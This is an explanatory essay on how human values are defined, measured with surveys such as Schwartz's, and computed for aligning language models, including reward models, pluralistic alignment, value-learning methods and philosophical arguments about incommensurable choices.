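# Individual values, group values and morality in the alignment of language models

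## What values are and how they are measured

Alignment means making an AI system act according to chosen human intentions or values. For a language model, a program that is trained on very large amounts of human writing and answers in text, this mostly means shaping which answers it gives. Computer scientists share the problem with philosophers, psychologists and economists, who studied human values for decades before language models existed and disagree about what a value is, who holds it and how it relates to morality.

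Suppose Ana, who works in her parents' hardware shop, asks a chatbot whether to accept a place at a university abroad. Good advice depends on whose values the model uses. Ana's own are the obvious candidate, but her parents have a stake in the answer, most people in her country may see family duty differently from her, and the company that trained the model has its own idea of good advice. Even if everyone agrees that Ana's values should count, they have to be put in a form the model can use, perhaps a set of numbers or a written description, and either form may leave out some of what matters to her. It is also unclear whether Ana has asked a moral question. Leaving would be wrong if she owes it to her parents to stay, but otherwise she is choosing between two decent lives.

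### Values and their neighbours

Ana's message could contain several kinds of statement that people mix up in ordinary speech. A value is a lasting standard of what is important or worth pursuing, and it guides choices across many situations. Ana, for example, values independence at work, among friends and in politics. A preference ranks one option above another, such as her preference for studying in Lisbon rather than Toronto. It may rest on a value or only on something like the weather. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as her view that the shop is dull. A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow, such as her family's rule that the eldest child takes over the business. A moral judgement is a verdict that an act, person or practice is morally right, wrong, good or bad. Ana makes one if she thinks it would be wrong to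 leave her father alone with the shop's debts.

Values and norms do not always match. Ana can know the family norm, reject it, and still value her family. *Values, Psychology of* (Oyserman, 2015) points out that two societies can both value achievement yet have very different norms about what to achieve and how. Inferring a value from an attitude is also risky, because several values can produce the same attitude. Ana may find the shop dull because she loves novelty or because she is ambitious, and a model could not infer which from her boredom alone.

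The distinction between values and morality is less clear. Oyserman counts both principles of right and wrong and priorities such as personal achievement as values, so on her account moral values are one kind of value. Psychologists' lists of values also include items that few people would call moral, such as pleasure and wealth.

### From Rokeach's list to Schwartz's circle

The American social psychologist Milton Rokeach set out one of the field's most widely used questionnaires in a 1973 book. He understood values as beliefs about ideal ways of behaving and ideal end states, and listed 18 "terminal" values, such as freedom and a world at peace, and 18 "instrumental" ones, such as honesty and ambition. Respondents ranked the values in each list by their importance as guiding principles in their lives. Rokeach had no theory from which to derive the items, so he took a much longer collection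 from earlier literature, interviews in Michigan and words for personality traits, and trimmed it until little overlap remained.

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, set out to supply the theory. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance, and guide the life of a person or "other social entity". This definition drops Rokeach's distinction between instrumental values (ways of behaving) and terminal values (end states), for which Schwartz found little evidence. In one study he cites, 166 Israeli teachers rated 16 values phrased both ways, and their ratings hardly differed. The definition also allows groups to hold values, and Schwartz has a separate theory for comparing whole cultures.

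Schwartz (2023) adds in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* that most acts serve some values at the expense of others. Going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but mean giving up some pleasure, excitement and independence. On this view, the trade-off among all the relevant values guides the act, so knowing that someone cares about tradition is of little use to an adviser who doesn't also know which values it competes with.

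Schwartz derived ten values from three requirements that he considers universal in human life: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival of groups.

| Value | Central goal | Broader group |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
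| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Thinking, choosing and creating for oneself | Openness to change |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
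| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Commitment to the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and for society | Conservation |

The rows follow the order of a circle, which closes with security next to power and has tradition and conformity sharing a wedge. Neighbouring values have compatible goals, such as success and authority, so one action can often serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict. A person who seeks novelty will find it hard to preserve old customs, and a person intent on personal success will often have less time for others who need help. In Ana's case, going abroad serves self-direction and stimulation, staying serves tradition, conformity and security, and achievement could favour either. If her parents need her, benevolence, which lies next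 to tradition and conformity on the circle, also favours staying.

To test the arrangement, Schwartz collected ratings of 56 specific values from 25,863 people in 97 samples across 44 countries. For each sample, he calculated the correlation between the ratings of every pair of values, then used a scaling program to place the values as points on a plane, with strongly correlated values close together. If the theory is right, the specific values that belong to each of the ten broader values should cluster, and the clusters should follow the order of the circle. Openness was opposite conservation in 96 of the 97 samples, and self-enhancement was opposite self-transcendence in 94. But all ten values formed separate clusters in only 29% of samples, and in most of the others some neighbouring values shared a cluster.

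Schwartz expects neighbouring values to blend, because he regards the circle as a continuum that researchers divide for convenience. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. The method also left some room for judgement, since researchers drew the boundaries between clusters themselves and counted a cluster if at least 70% of its items were ones assigned to it in advance. Most of the respondents were schoolteachers or university students, and the fit was somewhat poorer in the Far East and South America. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere experience conflict between openness and conservation, and between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. The evidence for these two broad oppositions is strong, but it is weaker for the exact order of all ten values. None of this evidence implies that people everywhere give the values the same weight.

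Because values form a continuum, anyone who wants to put them into a machine has to choose how many to distinguish. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) divides the continuum into four, ten or 19 values. The 19-value version splits benevolence, for instance, into being dependable and caring for others' welfare, which might well lead Ana to different choices.

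### How a questionnaire becomes a profile

A value profile describes, in numbers or words, how much weight a person, group or model gives to each of several values. Rokeach asked respondents to rank values. Schwartz switched to rating, so that people could give two values the same importance or reject a value. In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents read short phrases such as "social justice" and rate each one as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (of supreme importance) down to 0 (not important) and −1 (opposed to my values). Before rating a list, they choose its most and least important items, which anchors their use of the scale.

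People with little schooling find abstract phrases difficult, so Schwartz wrote brief descriptions of people for the Portrait Values Questionnaire. One describes a man to whom it is important to be rich and who wants expensive things. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-step scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The questionnaire never uses the word "value". When Israeli students completed both instruments, their scores for the same value correlated between .44 and .70. A group of students who repeated the portraits after two weeks gave fairly stable answers, with correlations between .66 and .88.

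The European Social Survey, a recurring survey of representative national samples, adopted a version with 21 portraits. Because this version has only two items for most values and three for universalism, it measures each value less reliably than a longer questionnaire would. Items that measure the same value agree only moderately, with an average reliability of .57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with .77 for the ten values in a newer 57-item version. The survey's researchers have since moved to 20 shorter, gender-neutral items, as *Revision and cross-cultural adaptation of the Human Values Scale for self-completion modes* (2025) reports.

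The World Values Survey, a series of national surveys that began in 1981, instead asks people about religion, family, work and politics, and researchers infer values from the pattern of answers. In one well-known set of items, by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, respondents choose among four goals for their country: keeping order, giving people more say, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. Choosing order and stable prices marks a respondent as "materialist", and choosing the other two as "postmaterialist". Schwartz, who was proposing a rival instrument, objected that such answers shift with the news. Replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" changes how many people count as materialists, depending on whether inflation or unemployment is the greater worry at the time. In one Israeli sample, the people who most wanted to give citizens more say were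 those who most valued tradition and security, probably because the government of the time was ignoring their protests. Schwartz's objection applies to inferring lasting personal values from these items, but sensitivity to events may be desirable when measuring what a country's people currently think about public questions.

Turning ratings into a profile takes simple arithmetic. In a simplified example, Ana and her brother Ben, who plans to stay in the shop, fill in a questionnaire with two portraits for each of four values. They rate each portrait from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

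| Value | Ana's ratings | Ana's score | Ana, centred | Ben's ratings | Ben's score | Ben, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 6, 6 | 6.0 | +1.0 | 4, 3 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Benevolence | 6, 5 | 5.5 | +0.5 | 5, 4 | 4.5 | +1.0 |
| Tradition | 5, 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 5, 4 | 4.5 | +1.0 |
| Power | 4, 4 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 2, 1 | 1.5 | −2.0 |
| Mean of all ratings | | 5.0 | | | 3.5 | |

Each score is the mean of the ratings for that value. Centring then subtracts the person's own mean across all the items. Ana and Ben have the same raw score for tradition, 4.5, but Ana gives nearly everything a high rating, and tradition falls below her average, while for Ben nothing ranks higher. An adviser who compared only the raw scores would conclude that tradition weighs equally with both of them. (A coding trap lies here too. GESIS, a German institute for the social sciences, documents the scale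 with 1 as "very much like me", so a user of its data who forgets to reverse the numbers gets everyone's priorities upside down.)

Schwartz makes this correction because people differ in how they use a rating scale, whatever its content, and because trade-offs among values depend on their relative importance. Centring in effect recovers the priorities that Rokeach got by ranking. But it also discards each person's mean rating. After centring, Ana's and Ben's scores each sum to zero, and no one can score high on everything. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that the mean may be meaningful, because values guide some people's lives more than others'. Among 54,673 adults from 29 European countries, the mean rating correlated .22 with having a sense of direction in life, and centring cut the correlation between valuing self-direction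 and having that sense of direction from .23 to .11. Centring had little effect on the correlation between religiousness and valuing tradition, which went from .33 to .30.

Their evidence doesn't settle the matter. The well-being measures were also self-ratings, two of them on agree–disagree scales, so a habit of agreeing could raise both sets of answers. Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should centre. The scoring manual for the 57-item version, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), prescribes centring for some analyses and not for others. Centred scores seem better for comparing priorities between people, such as Ana and Ben.

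How well a value profile predicts behavior varies a great deal. Among 200 Israelis, valuing tradition correlated .48 with being religious, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation. Among 3,210 South Africans, no value correlated more strongly than .18 with drinking alcohol. Oyserman reads the experimental literature as showing that values affect choices when something brings them to mind, and often not otherwise, which may explain part of the gap. A profile would probably be more useful to a model as a guide to which considerations matter to Ana than as a forecast of what she will do.

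### How human judgements enter a language model

Developers seldom train a model on value profiles. What they mostly collect is comparisons. A paid annotator reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and after many thousands of such choices the developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. The usual assumption is that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores, r(A) and r(B):

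P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of 1 means that A should win about 73% of comparisons. The developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, commonly through reinforcement learning, a process of trial and reward. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. The comparisons record annotators' preferences but not any values behind them. If annotators split 60 to 40 over advice like Ana's, the split appears only as a small gap of about 0.4 between two scores. Other people's values also affect the model. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, observe that managers and clients often decide which values the labels should favour, and that developers bring in their own values through choices such as how to filter training data.

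Training toward one score per answer suits a request on which people agree. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to serve people whose values differ, without fitting one average, and Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, sort the work on it by what a model should do with disagreement. Under Overton pluralism the answer covers the range of views that people actually support. Ana would get the case for going, the case for staying, and perhaps the case for deferring her place by a year. Steerable pluralism requires fidelity to one stated perspective: if Ana asks how her grandmother's religious community would see the choice, the model should reason from that community's commitments and avoid a caricature of them. In distributional pluralism, the model's answers, taken over many runs, should match the shares found in a population. Wu and Bodhwani write this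 as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y an answer, g the group of people who serve as the reference, and M and H stand for the model and the humans. If 50% of a population would tell Ana to go, 30% to stay and 20% to wait, the model should give those answers about that often. This makes good sense for simulating an opinion poll. As advice it is odd, because Ana asks once and would receive whichever view the draw happened to favour.

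The group g matters because a model can match a population's overall answers while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall 50–50 split but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. Anyone who claims that a model is pluralistic therefore has to say whose answers count as correct. Wu and Bodhwani also treat personalization separately, because predicting one user's wishes well is not evidence that a model represents a population's disagreements.

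### Two senses of "a model's values"

The last few paragraphs concern the human values that a model is meant to serve. People choose these values, deliberately or by default, when they pick annotators, write instructions for them or name a reference population. The phrase "a language model's values" can refer to these, but it often refers to the values that the model's own answers display. To measure those, a researcher can give the portraits to a chatbot, record how similar to itself it rates each person described, and compute a profile with the arithmetic used for Ana and Ben.

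A chatbot's questionnaire answers and its advice can differ without anything having gone wrong. Suppose a chatbot's answers give it a profile like Ana's, with self-direction at the top and tradition below average. If Ben asks whether to modernise the shop, a model that serves his values should still start from benevolence and tradition, which score +1.0 each in his profile. A reassuring questionnaire result can also mislead, because a chatbot might rate all the portraits in a balanced way and still nudge people like Ben toward leaving home in many conversations.

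## The case that values can be computed

To start from benevolence and tradition when Ben asks about the shop, a model needs an internal representation of those values. People who call values "computable" may mean that data can represent them, that a program can infer them from evidence such as a person's choices, or that a program can use them to decide what to do. One of these claims can be true without the others. A hospital board can record its values in a database without any machine inferring them, and a program could infer Ben's values correctly but still use them badly when advising him.

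### Representing values as data

In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) accept that values are abstract and that their meaning varies with the setting. They argue that a computer can store an abstract value together with the meanings it has in particular settings, so that people can go on debating the value while the machine checks whether the local meaning is satisfied. Their running example is uHelp, an app for finding people to help with things like lending chairs for a party or covering a shift. The first community to adopt it was a group of single mothers who cared about fairness, which to them meant that nobody should keep asking for help without offering any.

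The model starts with a taxonomy of values, in which arrows run from general ideas to more specific ones and never loop back. "Fairness", for example, leads to "balanced give and take". An idea may have more than one parent, as equal treatment is a case of both equality and social justice. The lowest level consists of properties, which are statements a program can check against its records. For balanced give and take, the property might be that a member asks for help no more often than she offers it. Osman and d'Inverno also consider counting only the times when someone chose her to help. A member who volunteers every week but never gets picked would then lose the right to ask for anything. They imagine the community noticing this and counting offers instead.

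A community that supports older people needed a different branch of the taxonomy, in which fairness means dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Its older members mostly ask for help, so a rule of balanced give and take would have worked against them. The fairness property holds if the difference between the actual distribution of tasks and a perfectly even one stays below a chosen threshold. The general taxonomy keeps both meanings of fairness, and each community decides how much weight to give each one.

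Importance is a number from −1 to 1, where negative numbers express degrees of opposition. Schwartz's survey, by contrast, has only one step for opposing a value. The community for older people assigns 0.9 to even workloads and 0 to both versions of give and take. People don't have to number every idea, because a program can fill the gaps if the importance of a general idea is an average of the importance of the ideas directly below it. Osman and d'Inverno justify the averaging with some modest requirements, for instance that raising the importance of a specific idea should never lower that of the general idea above it. However, the simple average they choose can lower an idea's importance even when nobody cares less about it. If fairness has one idea below it, with importance 0.9, and an engineer adds a minor one with importance 0.1, the importance of fairness drops to 0.5.

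To score behaviour, the program multiplies the importance of each property by the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it, then averages the results:

alignment = (sum of importance × satisfaction) / (number of properties)

Suppose a community assigns an importance of 1 to balanced give and take and 0.5 to even workloads, and its rules satisfy the first to degree 0.5 and the second to degree 0.9. Its alignment with its own idea of fairness is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475. The highest score it could get is 0.75, because the formula divides by the number of properties and not by their total importance. The scores can therefore rank two policies for one community, but they are a poor way to compare communities whose priorities differ.

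An error in the paper shows how much depends on specifying the properties correctly. Osman and d'Inverno describe balanced give and take as a limit on asking for more than one offers, but their formula counts it as satisfied when requests divided by offers is greater than 1. That rewards the greedy members whom the single mothers wanted to discourage. A program would apply the formula as written, even though a reader can see what they meant and invert the fraction.

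Even a correct property involves a choice among defensible meanings. *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (2024) measures equity in a simulation of four villages that share water. The measure is 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, so it equals 1 when everyone has the same amount. It uses the water available to each person rather than each village, so a village of 25 people enters the calculation 25 times. A measure by village would be just as easy to compute and could favour a different distribution.

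Osman and d'Inverno have a good reply to the worry that checkable properties reduce ethics to outcomes. A property can also describe an act, so a taxonomy could include a ban on lying that holds whatever the consequences. They are working with doctors at a Barcelona hospital to model four values from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. But their diagram for uHelp has no property beneath the idea of "fair reward", and they accept that some ideas may stay abstract for a while. The case for representation is therefore strongest where people can agree on what to check. In Ana's family, benevolence toward her parents could be defined as a weekly phone call, money sent home or Saturdays behind the counter, and these definitions would each lead to a different verdict on Toronto.

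### Scoring a rule by where it leads

Many arguments about values concern rules whose effects take time to appear. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to score a norm against a value, and *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) builds on it. Both papers treat the world as a set of states and actions as moves between them. A norm changes those moves. For example, if payday takes a worker from M euros to M + S, where S is her salary, a 20% income tax changes the result to M + 0.8S.

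A value then gives each move a number between −1 and 1 for how much better or worse the new state is than the old one. A norm is positively aligned with the value, in the words of Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, if it moves the system "towards more (less) preferred states", with the word in brackets covering negative alignment. Since one move rarely settles the matter, the score covers whole paths, which are chains of moves:

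alignment of norm n with value v = average, over all paths that n allows, of the average preference change per move

Barez and Torr illustrate this with a self-driving car that can be in a safe state, an unsafe state or an accident. Under the norm "always drive slow", the car stays safe, so the norm scores 0 for change in safety. Under "drive fast when safe", the car may go from safe to unsafe, a change of −0.2, and from there to an accident, a further −0.4. They put the average over four possible paths at about −0.22, so driving slowly is better aligned with safety. The same calculation for efficiency would presumably score the faster norm higher, and a designer could then see the size of the trade-off.

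The formalism is useful because it makes people spell out what they disagree about. Two engineers who reach different scores must differ over the possible paths, the effect of the norm or the preference numbers, and they can find out which. But it is still a crude measure. It treats all paths as equally likely, even though the move from unsafe to accident has a probability of 0.6 in the example. It also measures change, so a car that stays in the unsafe state throughout scores 0, the same as one that is always safe. Barez and Torr suggest adding probabilities. They acknowledge that nobody can list every path in a large world and that they have not tested the formalism on real data.

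### Inferring values from choices

Assigning numbers to values by hand is slow and invites mistakes, and questionnaires take a lot of human work. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) argue that a program should learn these numbers from people's judgements and behaviour. They also want the result to show which values lie behind a choice, unlike a reward model's score.

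Their method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which developers use for reward models. In this model, the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores. A program that observes enough choices can therefore infer the differences between scores but not the scores themselves, because scores of 12 and 11 predict the same choices as scores of 2 and 1.

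Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have a program first learn what each value means in a particular domain, which they call grounding, and then learn how much weight each person gives to each value. They illustrate the difference with two car routes. A short route through a congested city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who cares twice as much about efficiency gives the city route 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. She takes the motorway because it is only slightly slower and much less wasteful, so a prediction based only on her top value, efficiency, would have been wrong.

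For the grounding, experts compare pairs of examples on one value at a time, and say how much better one example is than the other. The size of the difference matters because trade-offs like the driver's depend on it. The program adjusts its scores until the Bradley–Terry formula reproduces the experts' comparisons. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that, if this succeeds and a chain of comparisons links all the examples, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, which doesn't affect any choice among those examples. They use comparisons here because behaviour alone reveals too little. If a driver always takes road A, an observer learns that she prefers it to B and C, but not how she ranks B against C.

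The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain a person's behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. The program guesses a set of weights, works out how someone with those weights would act, and compares how often that imaginary person and the real one take each action in each situation. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference and repeats the process.

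The researchers tested this in two simulations. In one, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism, which means following good practice, against "proximity", which means saving as many people as possible whatever the danger. In the other, drivers cross a network of 714 road segments modelled on Shanghai and weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program learned from 10,000 comparisons for each firefighting value and 7,000 for each driving value. To check the grounding, the researchers combined the learned scores using various weights and ranked random pairs of courses of action. The rankings matched the true ones at least 98% of the time for firefighters and every time for drivers.

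The program also recovered the firefighters' weights to within 0.002. It reproduced the drivers' choices of routes perfectly but sometimes got their weights wrong. One simulated driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, and the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save fuel in this network also tend to save time, so several sets of weights fit the same trips, which philosophers call underdetermination. The program still correctly predicted 95% of this driver's preferences between random pairs of routes.

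These are good results on a fairly easy test. The simulated people chose by the same kind of weighted sum that the method assumes, and they all agreed about what each value meant. The researchers also gave the program each simulated person's complete pattern of behaviour when it learned the weights, whereas a real application would have only a sample. The experiments show that the method can recover values if people fit its assumptions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it remains unclear how far the results carry over to real data, and note that people in multicultural societies may not agree on what values mean.

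*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) tests a related method from the same group on 3,492 real choices between two train routes, nine from each of 388 people in Switzerland. From each route's time, cost, frequency and number of changes, the program learned to reproduce every comparison about which route better served a given value. But the researchers had generated those comparisons from their own definitions of each value, so the perfect score is little evidence of what the travellers meant by those values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to sequences of decisions and groups people who weigh values similarly, but so far only in synthetic settings.

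Text offers far more evidence than route choices do. *Values in the Wild* (2025) draws on real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and identifies 3,307 distinct values in Claude's answers and 2,483 in users' messages. The two totals aren't directly comparable because the researchers counted only stated values for users but included implicit ones for Claude. Every value on Schwartz's and Rokeach's lists seems to have a counterpart in Claude's answers, which also contain many values missing from those lists, such as "logical coherence". *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) reviews earlier work of this kind and concludes that programs can map text to values at scale, but warns that methods which discover values from the data may also reproduce its cultural biases.

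### Using values to choose an answer

With scores and weights in hand, a program can choose in the same way as the driver. Suppose a model has drafted two replies to Ana. Answer A encourages her to take the place abroad and scores 0.9 on self-direction and 0.2 on security. Answer B recommends a course near home and scores 0.3 and 0.9. If Ana's weights are 0.7 for self-direction and 0.3 for security, the totals are

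A: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

B: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.48

and the model sends A. If w is the weight on self-direction and 1 − w the weight on security, the answers tie when 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.3w + 0.9(1 − w), which makes w about 0.54. Below that, the model sends B.

The best argument for this procedure is that Ana can contest it. She can say that her weight for security should be higher than 0.3, or that answer B deserves a higher score for self-direction because she would choose the course herself, and anyone can work out whether the correction changes the advice. A single reward score gives her nothing to correct. The procedure assumes that self-direction and security can be measured in the same unit, which philosophers who think some values are incommensurable would deny. It also needs fairly accurate weights. The program used on the Shanghai drivers underestimated one weight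 by 0.22. This did no harm on roads where the same driving saved both fuel and time, but the same error would lower Ana's weight of 0.7 to 0.48 and reverse the advice.

A developer can also tell a model which values to express and how strongly. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *VALUEFLOW* that values are a sounder basis for alignment than preferences because values are more stable. Their system extracts a value profile from what a person or group has written, steers a model toward that profile, and checks how strongly the answer expresses each value. It covers Schwartz's values, moral concerns from a psychological theory, and lists of duties and rights.

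Extraction uses an embedding, a map on which a program places texts so that similar ones lie close together. Kim and colleagues trained theirs on texts that seven language models had sorted by value, with people deciding the cases the models couldn't settle. To build a group's profile, the system scores the intensity of each value in each of the group's answers. It then averages the scores for each value, giving more weight to answers closer to that value on the map.

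Measuring intensity was hard. When Kim and colleagues asked several language models to rate texts from −10 (opposes the value) to 10 (supports it), the models disagreed about the direction for 48% of the items. Asking the models to rank texts against one another cut this to a still high 29% and brought the results closer to human labels. The researchers therefore built a database of about 10,000 ranked texts per value and converted the rankings into scores with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists. To score a new answer, a judge model ranks it among five texts from the database three times, and the system calculates the score from its placement.

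Language models do most of this checking, so it is important for its results to match human judgment. In a study with 25 human evaluators, the database scores differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, while individual models' ratings differed by 2.1 to 4.2 points. When people chose between two texts, they agreed with the database 85.3% of the time.

Kim and colleagues then tried to steer ten models on 500 prompts by telling them to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects a given value. Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Flash shifted a lot in both directions, while Claude-4-Sonnet and Phi-4 shifted little, especially when told to reject benevolence or concern for all people. The effect also varied by value, with conformity barely changing in either direction. Hedonism was easier to raise than to lower, while security mostly went down, probably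 because the models' usual answers already expressed so much of it. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

Steering toward several values at once was less precise. Two similar values added up roughly as expected, but when two values were opposed, the models tended to favour one and neglect the other. When the researchers set five values at different strengths, the one marked "strongly values" dominated the answer, and values the model was supposed to reject mostly just faded. A model given Ana's whole profile might therefore write as if self-direction were nearly all she cared about.

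Finally, Kim and colleagues tested whether profiles help a model predict what people think. They used OpinionQA, a collection of questions from American opinion polls with answers broken down by group. For each of 22 groups, they built a profile from 5% of the data and had a model predict the group's most common answer. They compared these predictions with those from a prompt that only named the group.

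| Model | All questions: group named | All questions: value profile | Race: group named | Race: value profile | Region: group named | Region: value profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 56.6% | 59.1% | 58.1% | 61.6% | 56.7% | 59.7% |
| Phi-4 | 51.2% | 55.7% | 42.8% | 52.5% | 60.3% | 57.2% |
| GLM-4 | 56.8% | 59.1% | 48.9% | 60.4% | 62.5% | 58.7% |

The overall gains are modest, between 2.3 and 4.5 percentage points. Two of the models gained much more for racial groups but did worse with the profile for regional groups. The comparison also favours the profile, because it contains information about how the group answered, while the other prompt contains only the group's name. Some of the gain may come from having any such information, whether or not it takes the form of values.

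The scores also can't be compared directly across values, which matters for Ana's two answers. Kim and colleagues calibrate each value separately and warn against treating the results as one common scale. A 6 for self-direction and a 6 for security are each high for that value, but they need not represent equal amounts of anything. Before a program could put such scores into a weighted sum, someone would have to decide how many points of security are worth one point of self-direction.

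## The case that computation leaves part of value out

A developer can decide that two points of security are worth one point of self-direction, but some philosophers think that for certain choices no correct exchange rate exists. Others object that a program can't learn what Ana wants just by watching what she does, or that scores and labels omit the reasons that make something a value to her.

### Options that no single scale can rank

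Engineers who combine values in a weighted sum tend to assume that right weights exist and that they can at least approximate them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin to deny this, on the grounds that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. But in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), the philosopher Ruth Chang reads Berlin as making the weaker claim that such values are incompatible, so people can gain more of one only by giving up some of another. For example, justice may require punishing a criminal when mercy would require forgiving him. Such conflicts are a reason to want weights, and they don't show that right weights don't exist. Chang also points out that people can rank things without a common unit, as when they list their priorities in order. The objection therefore needs cases in which even ranking fails.

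The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered one. A person can become a successful lawyer or a successful clarinettist, and neither career seems better. Chang named the reasoning the small-improvement argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out its premises. Applied to the two careers, they are:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
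2. A slightly improved legal career, say with a higher salary, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.

So the two original careers are not equally good either. If they were, anything better than one would be better than the other, just as a stick longer than one of two equal sticks is longer than both. Yet an extra 500 euros in salary from a law firm would hardly settle the matter for someone torn between law and music. The encyclopedia calls options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

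No single score can express this. Suppose a program gives the legal career 70 points. The musical career must also get 70, because neither career is better. The higher salary raises law to 71, so the program ranks law above music, which contradicts the third premise. Different numbers won't help, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A reward model has the same limitation. If annotators split evenly between law and music, and 73% of them prefer the improved legal career to the original, the usual formula predicts that 73% will also prefer it to music.

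One objection to the argument is that one career really is better, or the two are equal, and the person doesn't know which. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, answers with a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French forces and caring for his elderly mother. Even if the student could predict exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare, he might still be torn. The case is persuasive but not conclusive, since he might still not know how much each of those effects matters.

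John Broome and other philosophers think the difficulty comes from vagueness. Some men are borderline cases of "bald", and counting their hairs doesn't settle whether they are bald. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that law is the better career. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Broome's main argument relies on a disputed principle to which critics have found many counterexamples. But whether the cause is vagueness or incommensurability hardly matters to someone building an adviser, because in both cases a single score implies a definite ranking where there isn't one.

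Chang accepts that neither career is better than the other and that they aren't equal, but she denies that this makes them incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity*, she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. To argue that they are comparable, she imagines a line of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to somebody plainly bad, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is more creative than the bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. She thinks a small difference in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart remains comparable with each sculptor back up the line, including Michelangelo. Since Mozart is neither more creative than Michelangelo, nor less creative, nor equally creative, there must be a fourth relation between them, which Chang calls being "on a par".

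The step about small differences is open to doubt, because it resembles the reasoning that losing one hair never makes a man bald. But parity would matter to Ana, because if her options are on a par, she has good reason to regard either choice as justified, whereas Chang thinks that no choice between incomparable options could be objectively rational.

### Ways to compute with hard choices

The small-improvement argument rules out a single score, but programs can use other forms. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite empirical studies in which people's preferences left some pairs of options unranked, and recommend representations that allow for these gaps. One is a vector, which keeps a separate score for each value. Suppose law scores 8 for income and 3 for artistic satisfaction, and music scores 4 and 9. The program ranks one career above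 another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one, so it leaves law and music unranked. A ranking with gaps like this is called a partial order. If a rise in salary takes law's income score to 9, law is better than before but still not ranked above music, so all three of Raz's premises hold.

Wang objects that this rule leaves too many pairs unranked. It can't rank preventing the Holocaust above eating a piece of cake, because only the second option includes cake and so the first isn't better on every score. Yet nobody would find that choice hard. The rule also can't distinguish a hard choice from indifference. A shopper may not care whether she gets three apples and four oranges or one apple and seven oranges, and the rule leaves these options unranked too.

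Computation can still narrow down the options. Wang describes a study of how far donated livers should travel in the United States. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies and recorded the deaths, regional inequality and transport distances that each would produce. They could discard any policy that did worse than another on every measure, and they left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

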